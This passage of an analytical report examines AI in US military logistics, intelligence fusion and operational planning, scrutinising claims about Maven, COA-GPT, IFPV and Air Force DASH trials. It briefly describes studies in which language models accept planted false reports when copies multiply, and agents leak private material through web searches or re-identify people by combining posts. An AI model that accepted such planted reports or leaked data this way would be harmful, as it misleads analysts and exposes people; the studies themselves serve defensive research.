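That saving would have to be very large. DARPA spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme alone between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's history, although much of that went on computer hardware rather than AI. Even if the relevant total were only a few hundred million dollars, DART would have had to eliminate a great many flights and voyages to recover it. A faster plan saves money only if ships sail fuller, aircraft make fewer trips or equipment spends less time waiting on a dock.

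The timing makes it harder to believe that DART quickly repaid 30 years of research. Most US forces were already in the Gulf or on their way when the air campaign began in January 1991, so the prototype arrived too late to influence much of the build-up. It could still have saved money on later movements, including the return home, and DARPA may have counted the military value of having forces ready sooner. But DARPA doesn't seem to have published calculations that others could check. The increase in planning speed is credible, but the claimed payback is unproven and probably depends on a generous definition of savings.

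Much of the benefit also seems to have come from connecting a database to a simulation rather than from a major advance in machine reasoning. Logistics staffs are still asking for similar connections.

### Four steps to an ammunition delivery

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco chose artillery resupply as a case study because Maven lets the Army find and assign targets faster, so the guns can run out of shells sooner. They divide resupply into four steps, based on Army doctrine.

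1. Forecast the need. The staff estimates how much each unit will fire from the pace of operations, the planned targets and the enemy situation. Maven already contains the target information.
2. Find out what the units have. This step relies on the LOGSTAT reports, which an Army project called LOG TAK aims to make digital and more accurate.
3. Prepare the order. Staff check the units' figures by hand and contact supply points to see what is available. To keep a draft order up to date, Maven would need the location, stocks and readiness of supply units as well as those of the guns.
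4. Plan and carry out the delivery. The staff needs to know which trucks and crews are free and which roads are passable, and has to coordinate with commanders whose areas the convoys will cross. Maven would need a live map of routes and threats, and Army engineers are developing tools along these lines.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect such a system to produce a delivery plan in minutes, though they base this on commercial delivery software rather than a trial. They argue that the problem is mathematically the same as the one UPS solves daily, but acknowledge that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or under attack, and that adapting the software would take significant work. A company can also estimate its delays from millions of past deliveries, while an army entering a new war has to guess how many trucks it will lose on each road, and a small change in that guess can change the best plan.

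They still consider data access a bigger obstacle than software, and the battery example supports them. If the staff knows that its stock reports are a day old, it has to raise the reorder point by 129 rounds, over four times as much as the better demand forecast would lower it. If it thinks the reports are current and still orders at 717 rounds, the chance of running out rises from 5% to about 22%. Better forecasting software cannot make up for that, because the error is in the reported stock.

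Some units that hold the data are reluctant to share it because they worry that outsiders will misunderstand it, misuse it or find errors in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these concerns reasonable, but think the units should help connect the data properly rather than withhold it. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered every part of the Pentagon to follow the Pentagon's data-sharing rules and keep catalogues of the data it holds. Such an order can force units to share their data, but it won't make the data more accurate.

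### Transportation Command's wartime apps

During the Iran war, the US military's Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves US troops and cargo around the world, quickly built logistics tools using data that was already in one place. It put data scientists and engineers on the floor of its operations centre for the first time. Staff brought them problems, and the team had 24 hours to produce a first working version of a tool, which they then refined. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer, says the team built about 33 apps in the first two weeks.

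One tool went through incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect Transcom's work, such as changes in access to bases or restrictions on flying over a country. Another used the data on aircraft movements and cargo flows in Maven to produce a morning summary for the commander of what had moved in the past 24 hours and how much of it was late. Samuelson said this summary took about 15 seconds to produce, a job that had previously taken four or five people hours.

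The team could build an app in a day because Maven already held the data and gave them somewhere to run the app, which fits Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's argument. Samuelson also said that some of the prototypes are still in use, which is better evidence of their usefulness than the number 33. Many of the others may have been one-off dashboards that made sense to discard.

All of these figures come from one official, and none measures accuracy. Transcom could easily test the morning summary by comparing a month of its late-flight counts with Transcom's own records. The cable tool is riskier because, if it leaves out a government's decision to close its airspace, someone who reads only the summary can't tell. No test of either tool seems to be public.

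Transcom's commander, General Randall Reed, has been less specific about what AI contributed. When shipping through the Strait of Hormuz broke down, Transcom sent aircraft and other transport through alternative ports and airfields and spread its fuel across more storage sites. DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* quotes Reed crediting information technology and "some 'smart' systems" with helping commands see what was happening and develop options faster. He gave no figures for how much faster this was or how often the new options were better. Transcom said it routinely avoids plans with a single point of failure, so it would probably have rerouted much of this traffic without AI.

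### Savings claims from the Marines

The Marines are testing a single tool meant to cover forecasting, maintenance and movement. Planners currently have to search several databases and build a spreadsheet to check whether a deployed unit has what it needs, and this can take days. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, hopes that Manifest, a "logistics decision engine" from the company Tagup, can gather the data and compare courses of action by readiness, cost and risk within hours. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) describes the work as an extension of a $2.1 million contract. A few Marine units already use the software at lower levels.

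When an engine or transmission fails, the Marines' 1st Maintenance Battalion can repair it in-house, send it to a contractor or return it to a depot. The battalion has relied on historical averages and experience to choose. Tagup says its Manifest software simulates each option, using past records to forecast repair time, cost and future demand, and then recommends one. The best choice can depend on stock, since a slow, cheap repair may be fine with ten spare transmissions on the shelf but could leave a vehicle idle for weeks with none.

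Tagup says that in Marine medical logistics the software cut purchasing costs by 25% and the amount of material handled by 30%, "with no compromise to readiness". These figures come from the software's supplier, and a fair test would need comparable units that did not use the software. Readiness is especially hard to judge for medical stocks in peacetime, because some of the stock is held for rare surges in demand. A unit can cut its supply of blood bags by a third and see no effect until it has mass casualties.

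Other officials mostly claim that AI saves time. DVIDS's *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield* (2026), an article from the military's media service, says that the Army's Weapon System 360 does in minutes analysis that took weeks by hand. The system combines data on supplies, repair parts and industrial capacity to project a unit's future readiness. The Army could easily score these projections by recording what the system predicts for 100 units three months ahead, then counting how many predictions were right.

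The Marines' 2nd Logistics Group is developing the Logistics Capacity Estimator. According to DVIDS's *NPS Marine Corps Grad Delivers AI-Driven Decision Advantage to 2nd MLG*, the tool uses current unit data to show commanders whether they can support an operation from their own resources, and why. Commanders could check its answers against the next training exercise.

### Spare parts that take years to arrive

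The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the US armed forces, faces the data problem on a much larger scale. It supports $55 billion to $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year and handles roughly 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk (2026). Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said in October that the agency was working towards a single authoritative source of data, so that staff no longer have to consult several systems. It is also standardising how its staff work. If one depot counts a part awaiting repair as "in stock" and another doesn't, connecting their databases will produce a wrong total.

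The agency hopes to use better data to predict shortages earlier. These are still aims, but the case for them is strong because some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, according to Roberts. A forecast of average demand matters far more with waits that long than it does for a battery that can expect trucks within the week.

Suppose the forces use ten of a certain part each month, with a standard deviation of four, and a new order takes three years to arrive. The same formula gives a reorder point of about 400. If a war doubles the rate of use on the day the agency places its order, the stock runs out after 20 months, 16 months before the new parts arrive. Heavy use of munitions in wartime creates the same problem.

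A model trained only on peacetime records would probably fail to predict a doubling of demand, because those records contain no example of one. Planners can still use it to estimate what would happen if demand doubled, and order more parts in advance if the result worries them. Someone has to decide whether to pay for those extra parts, which may sit unused for years.

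## How does AI combine intelligence into an assessment?

An intelligence assessment is a staff's judgment of what an enemy has and intends, ideally with a statement of how sure the staff is and why. The staff has to work from reports that are incomplete, contradictory and sometimes planted, and it usually can't check them as easily as a logistics staff can check a doubtful stock figure by sending someone to count the shells.

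Analysts have far more raw material than they can look at. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before tools like Maven existed, his people spent about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it.

### From sensor feed to summary

Suppose a headquarters wants to know whether there is a missile launcher at a port. A drone films the port, a radar satellite passes over it, a listening post picks up a radio call and an informant sends a message. Turning this material into an answer takes roughly six steps.

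| Step | Main technology | Error it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the feeds | Ordinary software | A wrong time or position, or a gap in coverage that looks like an empty port |
| Detect objects in images | Image recognition | A fuel truck labelled as a launcher, or a launcher missed |
| Match records of the same thing | Ordinary software, often with statistical matching | One launcher counted twice, or two counted as one |
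| Link the records in a shared data model | Ordinary software | A launcher attached to the wrong unit or building |
| Retrieve relevant reports | Search software, sometimes with a language model | An outdated report included, or a contradictory one left out |
| Draft a summary or answer | Language model | An invented detail, or a "possibly" that becomes a fact |

US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. Image recognition puts a yellow box around a possible target on the user's screen, and a person confirms or rejects the label. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts in the XVIII Airborne Corps. It did worse on scenes outside the desert, which dominated its training data. The software has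 probably improved, but newer accuracy figures don't seem to be public.

Matching detections is hard because targets can move between them. Suppose the drone films a launcher at 10:00 and the satellite detects one four kilometres away at 10:10. A truck driving at 40 km/h covers almost seven kilometres in ten minutes, so this could be one launcher or two. A rule that merges the two detections will sometimes count two launchers as one, while a stricter rule will sometimes count the same launcher twice. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published how Maven matches detections or how often it gets them wrong.

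Maven uses Palantir's Ontology as its shared data model, which connects data to real things such as facilities and equipment, as Vincent explains. The launcher becomes a single object, with a type, a position and a history, that everyone with access can see. If an analyst corrects its position, everyone sees the correction, but mistakes spread the same way. If an old record still lists a building as a barracks after its conversion to a warehouse, it will mislead every planner who clicks on the building.

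Language models are used mainly at the end of the process. Maven has tools that answer questions about uploaded documents, and assistants that draw on the command's own information. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. An analyst can check a pattern, such as a launcher leaving the port every third night, against the detections, but it is much harder to check an interpretation of what the enemy intends.

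Uncertainty can also get lost between steps. Image-recognition software may label an object as a launcher with a score of 55%, but the map shows only an icon, and the summary then lists a launcher at the port without the score. Each step needs to pass on the score as well as the label.

### When three reports are worth one

Suppose that before any reports arrive, the staff puts the chance of a launcher at the port at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each report is four times as likely to arrive if the launcher is there as if it isn't, so each one multiplies the odds by four. With n independent reports,

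posterior odds = (1/9) × 4ⁿ

Three independent reports raise the odds to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%. But if all three repeat one informant, the staff should count them as one report, which gives odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%. A commander might reasonably act at 88% but would have reason to send another drone at 31%.

Reports that share a source often aren't exact copies, so each may add a little information. Suppose an informant is right 85% of the time, and three analysts each read the original message, with a one in 14 chance of reversing its meaning. Each analyst's report is then right 80% of the time, so a single report multiplies the odds by four. If all three agree, the probability rises from 31% after one report to about 39%, because they are unlikely to have all misread the message. More analysts would raise it almost no further, since the informant may still be wrong. A second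 report from a separate source, also right 80% of the time, would raise it from 31% to 64%.

This problem is much older than AI. The US belief in 2002 that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him.

Copying is also common in the news that intelligence staffs use as open sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-identical text in other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share is higher, because many copies lay outside the sample and the software missed reworded ones.

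### Do language models count copies as confirmation?

Metales and colleagues gave language models reports containing false claims about invented people, so the models had only the reports to rely on. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports attributed to different outlets. For Llama 3.2, which is even smaller, acceptance rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report.

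Identical copies of a report had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable model in the test. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. But when the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every claim. This matters for intelligence because each agency writes up the same information in its own words.

The researchers then added a note that the identical reports all came from one wire story. The note had little effect on Phi4, which still accepted 82% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of them, but it also stopped accepting true claims. That is an overreaction, because three copies of a report provide as much evidence as one, and Gemini had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report.

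Newer models can do much better when they know exactly how the reports depend on each other. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built 2,976 small puzzles with exact answers. Each puzzle had three reports from each of two sources, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated.

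In one set of puzzles, the errors of reports from the same source had a correlation of 0.3, so three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them almost exactly that weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them a weight of about 2.6, which is overconfident, while GPT-6 Luna gave them about 0.7 and stayed too close to the starting probability. Haiku and Luna are smaller models and ran with their reasoning modes off, so the test can't show whether model size or the lack of reasoning caused the errors.

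Telling a model to count each source only once is an obvious safeguard, but it can make the model's answers worse. Shao and colleagues tested a version that told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports shared a source label but erred independently, the instruction moved the two best models' answers from almost exactly right to typically about 21 percentage points off. Something similar could happen with three photographs from one satellite on different days, because cloud on Monday doesn't make Wednesday's picture unclear.

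The best current models can weigh dependent reports correctly, at least in puzzles that give them the reliabilities and correlations. Real intelligence reports rarely include either number, so the staff has to estimate both, which it can't do without knowing which reports share a source.

### Do current systems track where a claim came from?

Palantir's commercial software can show which datasets fed a particular table, and Maven runs on the same platform, so an analyst may be able to trace a map icon back to a drone feed. But such a record can't show that two informants heard the same rumour, or that an allied agency's report is a rewrite of an American one. No public evidence shows that Maven tracks whether sources depend on each other in these ways.

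Software can't reliably work it out afterwards either. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded. They also checked how many of the names, dates and numbers in a report were new. This caught between 81% and 91% of the reworded articles, depending on the model that wrote them. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists wrote from the same source, because journalists, like intelligence officers, add details of their own.

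The more reliable method is to record a report's origin when it first enters the system. This is difficult because agencies protect their informants' identities even from each other, and two agencies may unknowingly run the same person under different code names. An agency could label its own reports with codes that show when two share a source without revealing who the source is. Matching codes between agencies would require a trusted office with access to both agencies' lists.

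Researchers have built systems that grade evidence before a language model sees it. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) describes one that analyses malicious software. The system collected 489 pieces of evidence, such as file fingerprints and network addresses, and found only 48 well corroborated enough to trigger automatic defences. A language model then used the graded evidence to write a report on one malware sample. Of the report's 16 statements, 15 cited a supporting record, and none cited a record that didn't exist.

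That design is promising, but the corroboration is weaker than it looks. Of the 48 pieces, 34 were file fingerprints that matched entries in a public database of malicious software. The test samples had come from that same database, so a match was almost guaranteed. The example shows why citations aren't enough, since a statement can cite two genuine records that come from the same source.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on open-source intelligence, sets a higher standard. A system should make every claim traceable, state its confidence accurately and show where sources disagree, and an analyst should then check the result. None of the papers reviewed demonstrated a language-model system that fully met this standard. Classified systems might do better, but their users have published no tests that show it.

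### How good are machine-written summaries?

Few public tests use real military intelligence, so the best evidence comes from news and disaster relief. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test of four AI assistants, in which journalists from 22 broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions, in 31% and major factual errors in 20%. The assistants were consumer products from mid-2025, so current models with access to a well-kept archive should do better.

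Situation reports on disasters are closer to military work, because a headquarters uses them to learn what has happened, what people need and who is responding. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 reports by humanitarian organisations with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from social media posts, and scored each on how fully it covered 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, damage and access. For Cyclone Idai, which hit southern Africa in 2019, the best set of machine reports scored 0.827, about the same as the human reports at 0.821.

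The reports differed much more in their figures. Across the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. Most of the gap arose because the posts lacked those figures. When Kumar checked a sample of 50 official figures that his software couldn't find in the posts, 45 were indeed missing, so no model could have included them. The models mostly repeated the posts faithfully, and 24 of 25 figures sampled from the machine reports came from the posts. But a headquarters that judged the drafts by whether every heading had text under it would have thought them as good as the official reports.

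For all five disasters, the machine drafts also stated their date, issuing organisation and other details of origin less often than the human ones. The date is especially important because a casualty figure that is two days old can badly mislead a planner.

A good summary also needs calibrated uncertainty, meaning that about 70% of the statements a model calls 70% likely turn out to be true. In Shao and colleagues' puzzles, two current models could calculate such probabilities when they had all the inputs. The test with invented people is closer to an analyst's situation, because the models didn't know how reliable the reports were. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed to answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the false claims after one report, which is sensible. After three differently worded reports, it was never unsure and accepted all the false claims.

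An intelligence agency could test this more directly by giving a model the reports available on 200 past questions, having it put a probability on each answer, and comparing those probabilities with what analysts later learned. The test would need a model whose training ended before the answers became public.

### Did 20 people really do the work of 2,000?

The claim that about 20 people with Maven matched the 2003 targeting cell comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief on how the XVIII Airborne Corps developed the system. CSIS quotes the passage, and *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET publication that Probasco co-wrote, repeats the claim and cites only the earlier brief. The three publications therefore provide only one piece of evidence for the figure.

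It isn't clear who produced the figure. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps took part in the project under a formal agreement and shared data from Maven. Probasco cites no measurement for the comparison and doesn't define the "performance" that the two cells shared, so the figure may well be the corps' own estimate.

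The two numbers may also count different things. The brief says the corps had "roughly 20 people in its targeting cell", but that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which could include people who supported it from elsewhere. If so, a fair comparison would also count everyone who supplied Maven's feeds, checked its labels and maintained its software. Engineers from the companies involved worked next to the soldiers during the exercises. By 2026 the comparison was worded more simply, as a 20-person team doing what had "required a team of 2,000".

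A large saving is still plausible. If Cukor's 97% applied to the 2003 cell, software that did all the gathering would let 60 people do the work of 2,000 without being any better at analysis. His figure was a remark in an interview, not a measurement, but it shows how joining up databases could account for most of the claimed saving.

The brief states a goal for speed but reports no result. Army leaders hoped that units could choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour, which would give each member of a 20-person cell 72 seconds per decision. CSIS cites an unnamed official's estimate that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times, but neither number has a published method.

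None of this measures accuracy. The brief mentions that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. This suggests that users were paying attention, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed. The Army could measure this in an exercise, where the organisers know what is on the ground. Two cells could work through the same targets, one with Maven and one without, while observers recorded the time taken, the total staff on each side, and how many targets each cell got right, got wrong or missed.

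### When the answer is more secret than the data

Combining data can also reveal information that no single source contains. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, a vice president in Broadcom's security business. A military organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer is a list of weak points that an enemy would want more than any of the four datasets. Lee's company sells data protection, but the risk he describes is real.

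Pieces of information that reveal little separately can reveal more when combined, which security researchers call the mosaic effect. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives an example with public data. A researcher posts a conference's acceptance email with the personal details blacked out and mentions that it is for their first paper. Another of their posts, about food near campus, shows which city they are in. An AI agent can combine the two posts with the conference's public list of papers, authors and universities to narrow down who the researcher is. The same method could identify a soldier or locate a unit.

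An agent can also leak information through its web searches. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines agents that use both private documents and web search. Each search may look harmless, but someone who sees all of them can reconstruct parts of the private material. If a planning agent looked up a port's crane capacity, its tide tables and the weight of a particular tank, anyone who saw those searches could guess a good deal about the plan.

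The usual controls don't fully deal with this. Maven can restrict data by a user's role and clearance, but a user authorized to see all four of Lee's datasets can still produce the list. Software that gives each answer the highest classification among its sources would also classify the list too low. US rules let officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts when the combination reveals something new. But those rules were written for people who compile documents now and then, and an assistant that answers thousands of questions a day may create a new compilation with each answer. A second program could send a security officer any answer that names a unit's weaknesses or future movements, but it would miss answers that are revealing only when combined with something the enemy already knows.

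## Can AI write a workable operational plan?

Suppose analysts conclude that there is a launcher at the port, and a commander wants it destroyed before a convoy passes on Thursday. A language model can write a convincing one-page plan in under a minute. To work, the plan has to pass four tests, and software can help much more with some of them than with others.

| A workable plan | How this one could fail | How a staff can check |
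|---|---|---|
| Meets the objective | The strike takes place on Friday, after the convoy has passed | Compare the plan with what the commander asked for |
| Respects physical and legal limits | The aircraft lack the fuel to get home, or the bomb would also hit a hospital | Software can check fuel and protected sites, but people must judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive |
| Fits other units' plans | It relies on a tanker aircraft that another mission is using | Software can find the clash if both plans are in the same system |
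| Survives the enemy's reactions | The enemy moves its air defences after the first aircraft appear | Play the plan out against a simulated or human opponent |

The enemy's reactions are the hardest part of a plan to check. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) warn in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that a plan based on a wrong prediction of the enemy's moves may fail. They also note that few evaluations of complete planning systems are public, because of military secrecy and companies' commercial interests. Most of the useful evidence comes from a modified video game, a simple air-combat simulator and a series of US Air Force trials.

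### COA-GPT, from a video game to Fort Irwin

COA-GPT is an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory that generates courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built it on GPT-4 Turbo, with a second version that could also read maps. They didn't retrain the model, but instructed it to act as a commander's assistant and gave it excerpts from Army doctrine on types of attack and defence.

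A planner gives the model the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every known unit with its coordinates. The model returns several plans, each with a name, a short explanation and one command for every friendly unit. The planner picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language. Once the planner approves the result, the software simulates the battle several times and reports the score and the losses.

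Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. The model could only order a unit to move to a point, fighting anything it met on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Each unit followed its first command for the whole battle.

The enemy was just as rigid. Its ground units held fixed positions at the crossings and fired at anything within range, while its aviation unit flew a set patrol. A plan could therefore do well without having to handle a change in enemy tactics.

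The paper reports that COA-GPT outperformed an expert human and programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error. But the scoring was lenient about casualties. A side gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each of its own units that was destroyed or retreated over a bridge. Trading one unit for one of the enemy's therefore left the score unchanged. *New Scientist* reported in March 2024 that the GPT-4 versions lost more of their own units than the older AI programs did. A commander who needs those units for the next battle might prefer the lower-scoring plan.

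The test of human feedback was also narrow. To keep the comparison consistent, every plan received the same two corrections. The first told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to send only the scout to one bridge, split the other ground units into two groups and attack the enemy's artillery. Those corrections contain much of a good plan, so any improvement shows that the model can follow an expert's instructions, not that it could have found the same ideas itself.

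By July 2026 COA-GPT had been included in the Army's largest field experiment, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in California. Soldiers could now direct it by drawing on a shared map as well as typing. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) says the goal is to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Amar Marathe, who manages the programme, said a major challenge is communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team, which is the first of the four tests.

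The article came out halfway through the experiment, still describes COA-GPT as a testbed, and gives no measured results. The Army doesn't seem to have published any since. The field trial shows that soldiers can use the tool outside a laboratory, but there is no public evidence yet that its plans are better than theirs.

### Why a fluent plan can break its constraints

A language model writes a plan a few characters at a time, choosing each piece to fit the text so far. That process doesn't automatically keep a running total of fuel, ammunition or time. Suppose a tanker can supply 60,000 pounds of fuel, and a plan sends it three groups of fighters that each need 25,000. Each sentence about refuelling may read well, but the plan is 15,000 pounds short.

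Recent models often do the arithmetic needed to catch such an error, but a large plan requires many of these calculations. If a plan has 40 constraints and the model meets each one 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 40 in only about 67% of plans.

AI models have improved quickly at simple planning puzzles. In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of block-stacking puzzles. A year later OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 98% of them, but only 24% of a set with longer solutions. In 2025 Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from a planning competition as LAMA, a well-known conventional planning program. GPT-5 did worse when they replaced the meaningful names with random ones, which suggests that it still relied partly on familiar wording.

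So the claim that language models can't plan is out of date. But these puzzles come with every rule stated exactly, which is rarely true of the problems a military planner gets.

Pairing the model with a solver can help. The model turns the planner's request into constraints, and the solver finds a plan that meets them. The solver won't allocate the same fuel twice, but if the model leaves a Thursday deadline out of the constraints, the plan may miss it.

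In the other design, the model drafts the plan and a checker tests it. The checker reports that the tanker is 15,000 pounds short, the model moves one group of fighters to a second tanker, and the checker tests the whole plan again. When Valmeekam and colleagues sent a checker's error messages back to GPT-4, it solved 82% of a sample of the block puzzles. In the example with 40 constraints, a checker that caught nine in ten violations would raise the share of sound plans from 67% to about 96%, if the repairs caused no new errors.

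Planners can also use programs that don't rely on a language model. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a program that searches for better starting positions for ground forces and simulates the results. It was fast enough to support decisions during some battles. In others, it could show commanders the best options it had found so far while it kept searching.

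In all these designs, the checker tests only the constraints that someone has entered, so a plan can pass every check and still, on a cloudy day, send an aircraft whose sensor can't see through cloud.

### IFPV tests its plans against an opponent

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, developed in China, that combines a checker with a simulated enemy. The framework plans bomber raids on a defended command centre in five steps.

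1. A "Pathfinder" agent looks for routes that avoid the main threats.
2. An "Analyst" agent estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and time.
3. A "Planner" agent combines these into timed actions for each bomber and fighter.
4. A rule-based checker looks for violations, such as missiles that an aircraft doesn't have, and sends them back to the Planner for repair.
5. A simulator flies the plan many times against an opponent that predicts where the aircraft will go and directs its air defences accordingly. The attackers can't change the plan on the way.

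Compared with a single language model that writes the whole plan in one step, the paper's system raised mission success from 72% to 86%, a relative improvement of 19.4%. It also cut average losses from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33, which the paper reports as a 41.7% reduction in operational cost. Both gains came against a simpler opponent that didn't predict the attackers' movements.

Against the predictive opponent, the framework's plans did less well, though still better than those of any single model.

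| Source of the plan | Missions that succeeded against the predictive opponent |
|---|---|
| IFPV | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% |
| GLM-5 | 13% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 3% |

The gap between the best and worst single models is almost four times the framework's lead over the best model. A headquarters could therefore lose far more by choosing the wrong model than it would gain from the framework's extra steps. Newer models would probably change the ranking again.

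Huang and colleagues also removed the agents one at a time to see what each contributed. Without the Pathfinder, success against the simpler opponent fell to 65%, below the single model's rate. They didn't test a version without the checker, so the experiment supports the design as a whole but can't show how much the checking helped.

A plan's score also depended heavily on the defender. In the easier scenario, Gemini's plans succeeded 100% of the time when the language model GLM-5 ran the defence, 59% against the simpler opponent and 48% against the predictive one. Huang and colleagues say that the predictive opponent defeats plans 31.8% more often than the simpler one. But across the eight pairings in their main comparison, the average share of failed missions rose from about 66% to 72%, a much smaller difference.

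A prediction model can even make an opponent weaker. One plan succeeded 90% of the time against a version that had not learned to concentrate on the bombers, but only 62% of the time against an opponent that made no predictions. A staff that tested its plan against the flawed version would have greatly overestimated its chances of success.

In a smaller comparison, experts ranked seven of the framework's plans in the same order as the simulator, except that they swapped the top two. A language model that scored the written plans ranked one of them fourth, but that plan suffered severe losses in the simulator and came sixth. This is a good reason to simulate a plan and ask an experienced planner about it before trusting a model's opinion.

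The simulator is very simple. Its battlefield is flat, each battle lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, and its mechanics centre on movement, firing and damage. It has no allied units whose own plans must be taken into account. A US Army project aims to bring simulation closer to real operations. Corbett (2026) says in *AGAMOTTO* that current command software has no built-in way for commanders to try out courses of action during an operation. The tool he describes would add one, but it is still in development.

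### The Air Force trials at Nellis

The most widely quoted result on AI planning comes from a series of US Air Force trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Shadow Operations Center-Nellis hosts them in an unclassified building in downtown Las Vegas. Each trial brings software developers and military operators together, typically for about two weeks.

| Trial | Reported result |
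|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Ten machine plans in about eight seconds, against three human plans in about 16 minutes, but some machine plans would not have worked |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of human plans |
| MASH, May 2026 | One captain's estimate that his team did five or six tasks in the time of one |
| DASH, July 2026 | No published figures on the quality of the plans |

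In DASH 2, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude said that the errors in the machine plans were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the tools were 400 times as fast as the staff, but this counts only the time spent writing plans. If an experienced planner needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three.

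The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Software errors often share a cause like this, so one fix can correct hundreds of recommendations, but hundreds will be wrong in the same way if nobody finds the cause.

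The 97% figure comes from DASH 3, in which six companies and one military team tested tools with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from the public affairs office of the Air Force wing involved, quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment. He said the systems could generate plans in under a minute and that the "best in machine-class" solutions were 97% viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the same standard.

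The 97% is the best tool's score, and the Air Force hasn't published the scores of the others. Picking the best of seven inflates the result a little. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans and got 90% of them right, the luckiest would typically score about 97%. Even 90% would be far better than 48%.

Air Force evaluators scored the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account includes the evaluators' names, the number of plans, or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. The smallest samples that could produce these percentages are 28 plans out of 29 and 10 out of 21, and even then the gap would probably not be due to chance if the plans were independent. They may not have been, because a tool that solves one problem can produce dozens of similar valid plans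 for it, so the number of separate problems would be more informative.

The best tool also had an advantage because its company had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance before running the software. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, so a team could do this by hand. The published planning time doesn't seem to include that work, and in a war the material would change every day.

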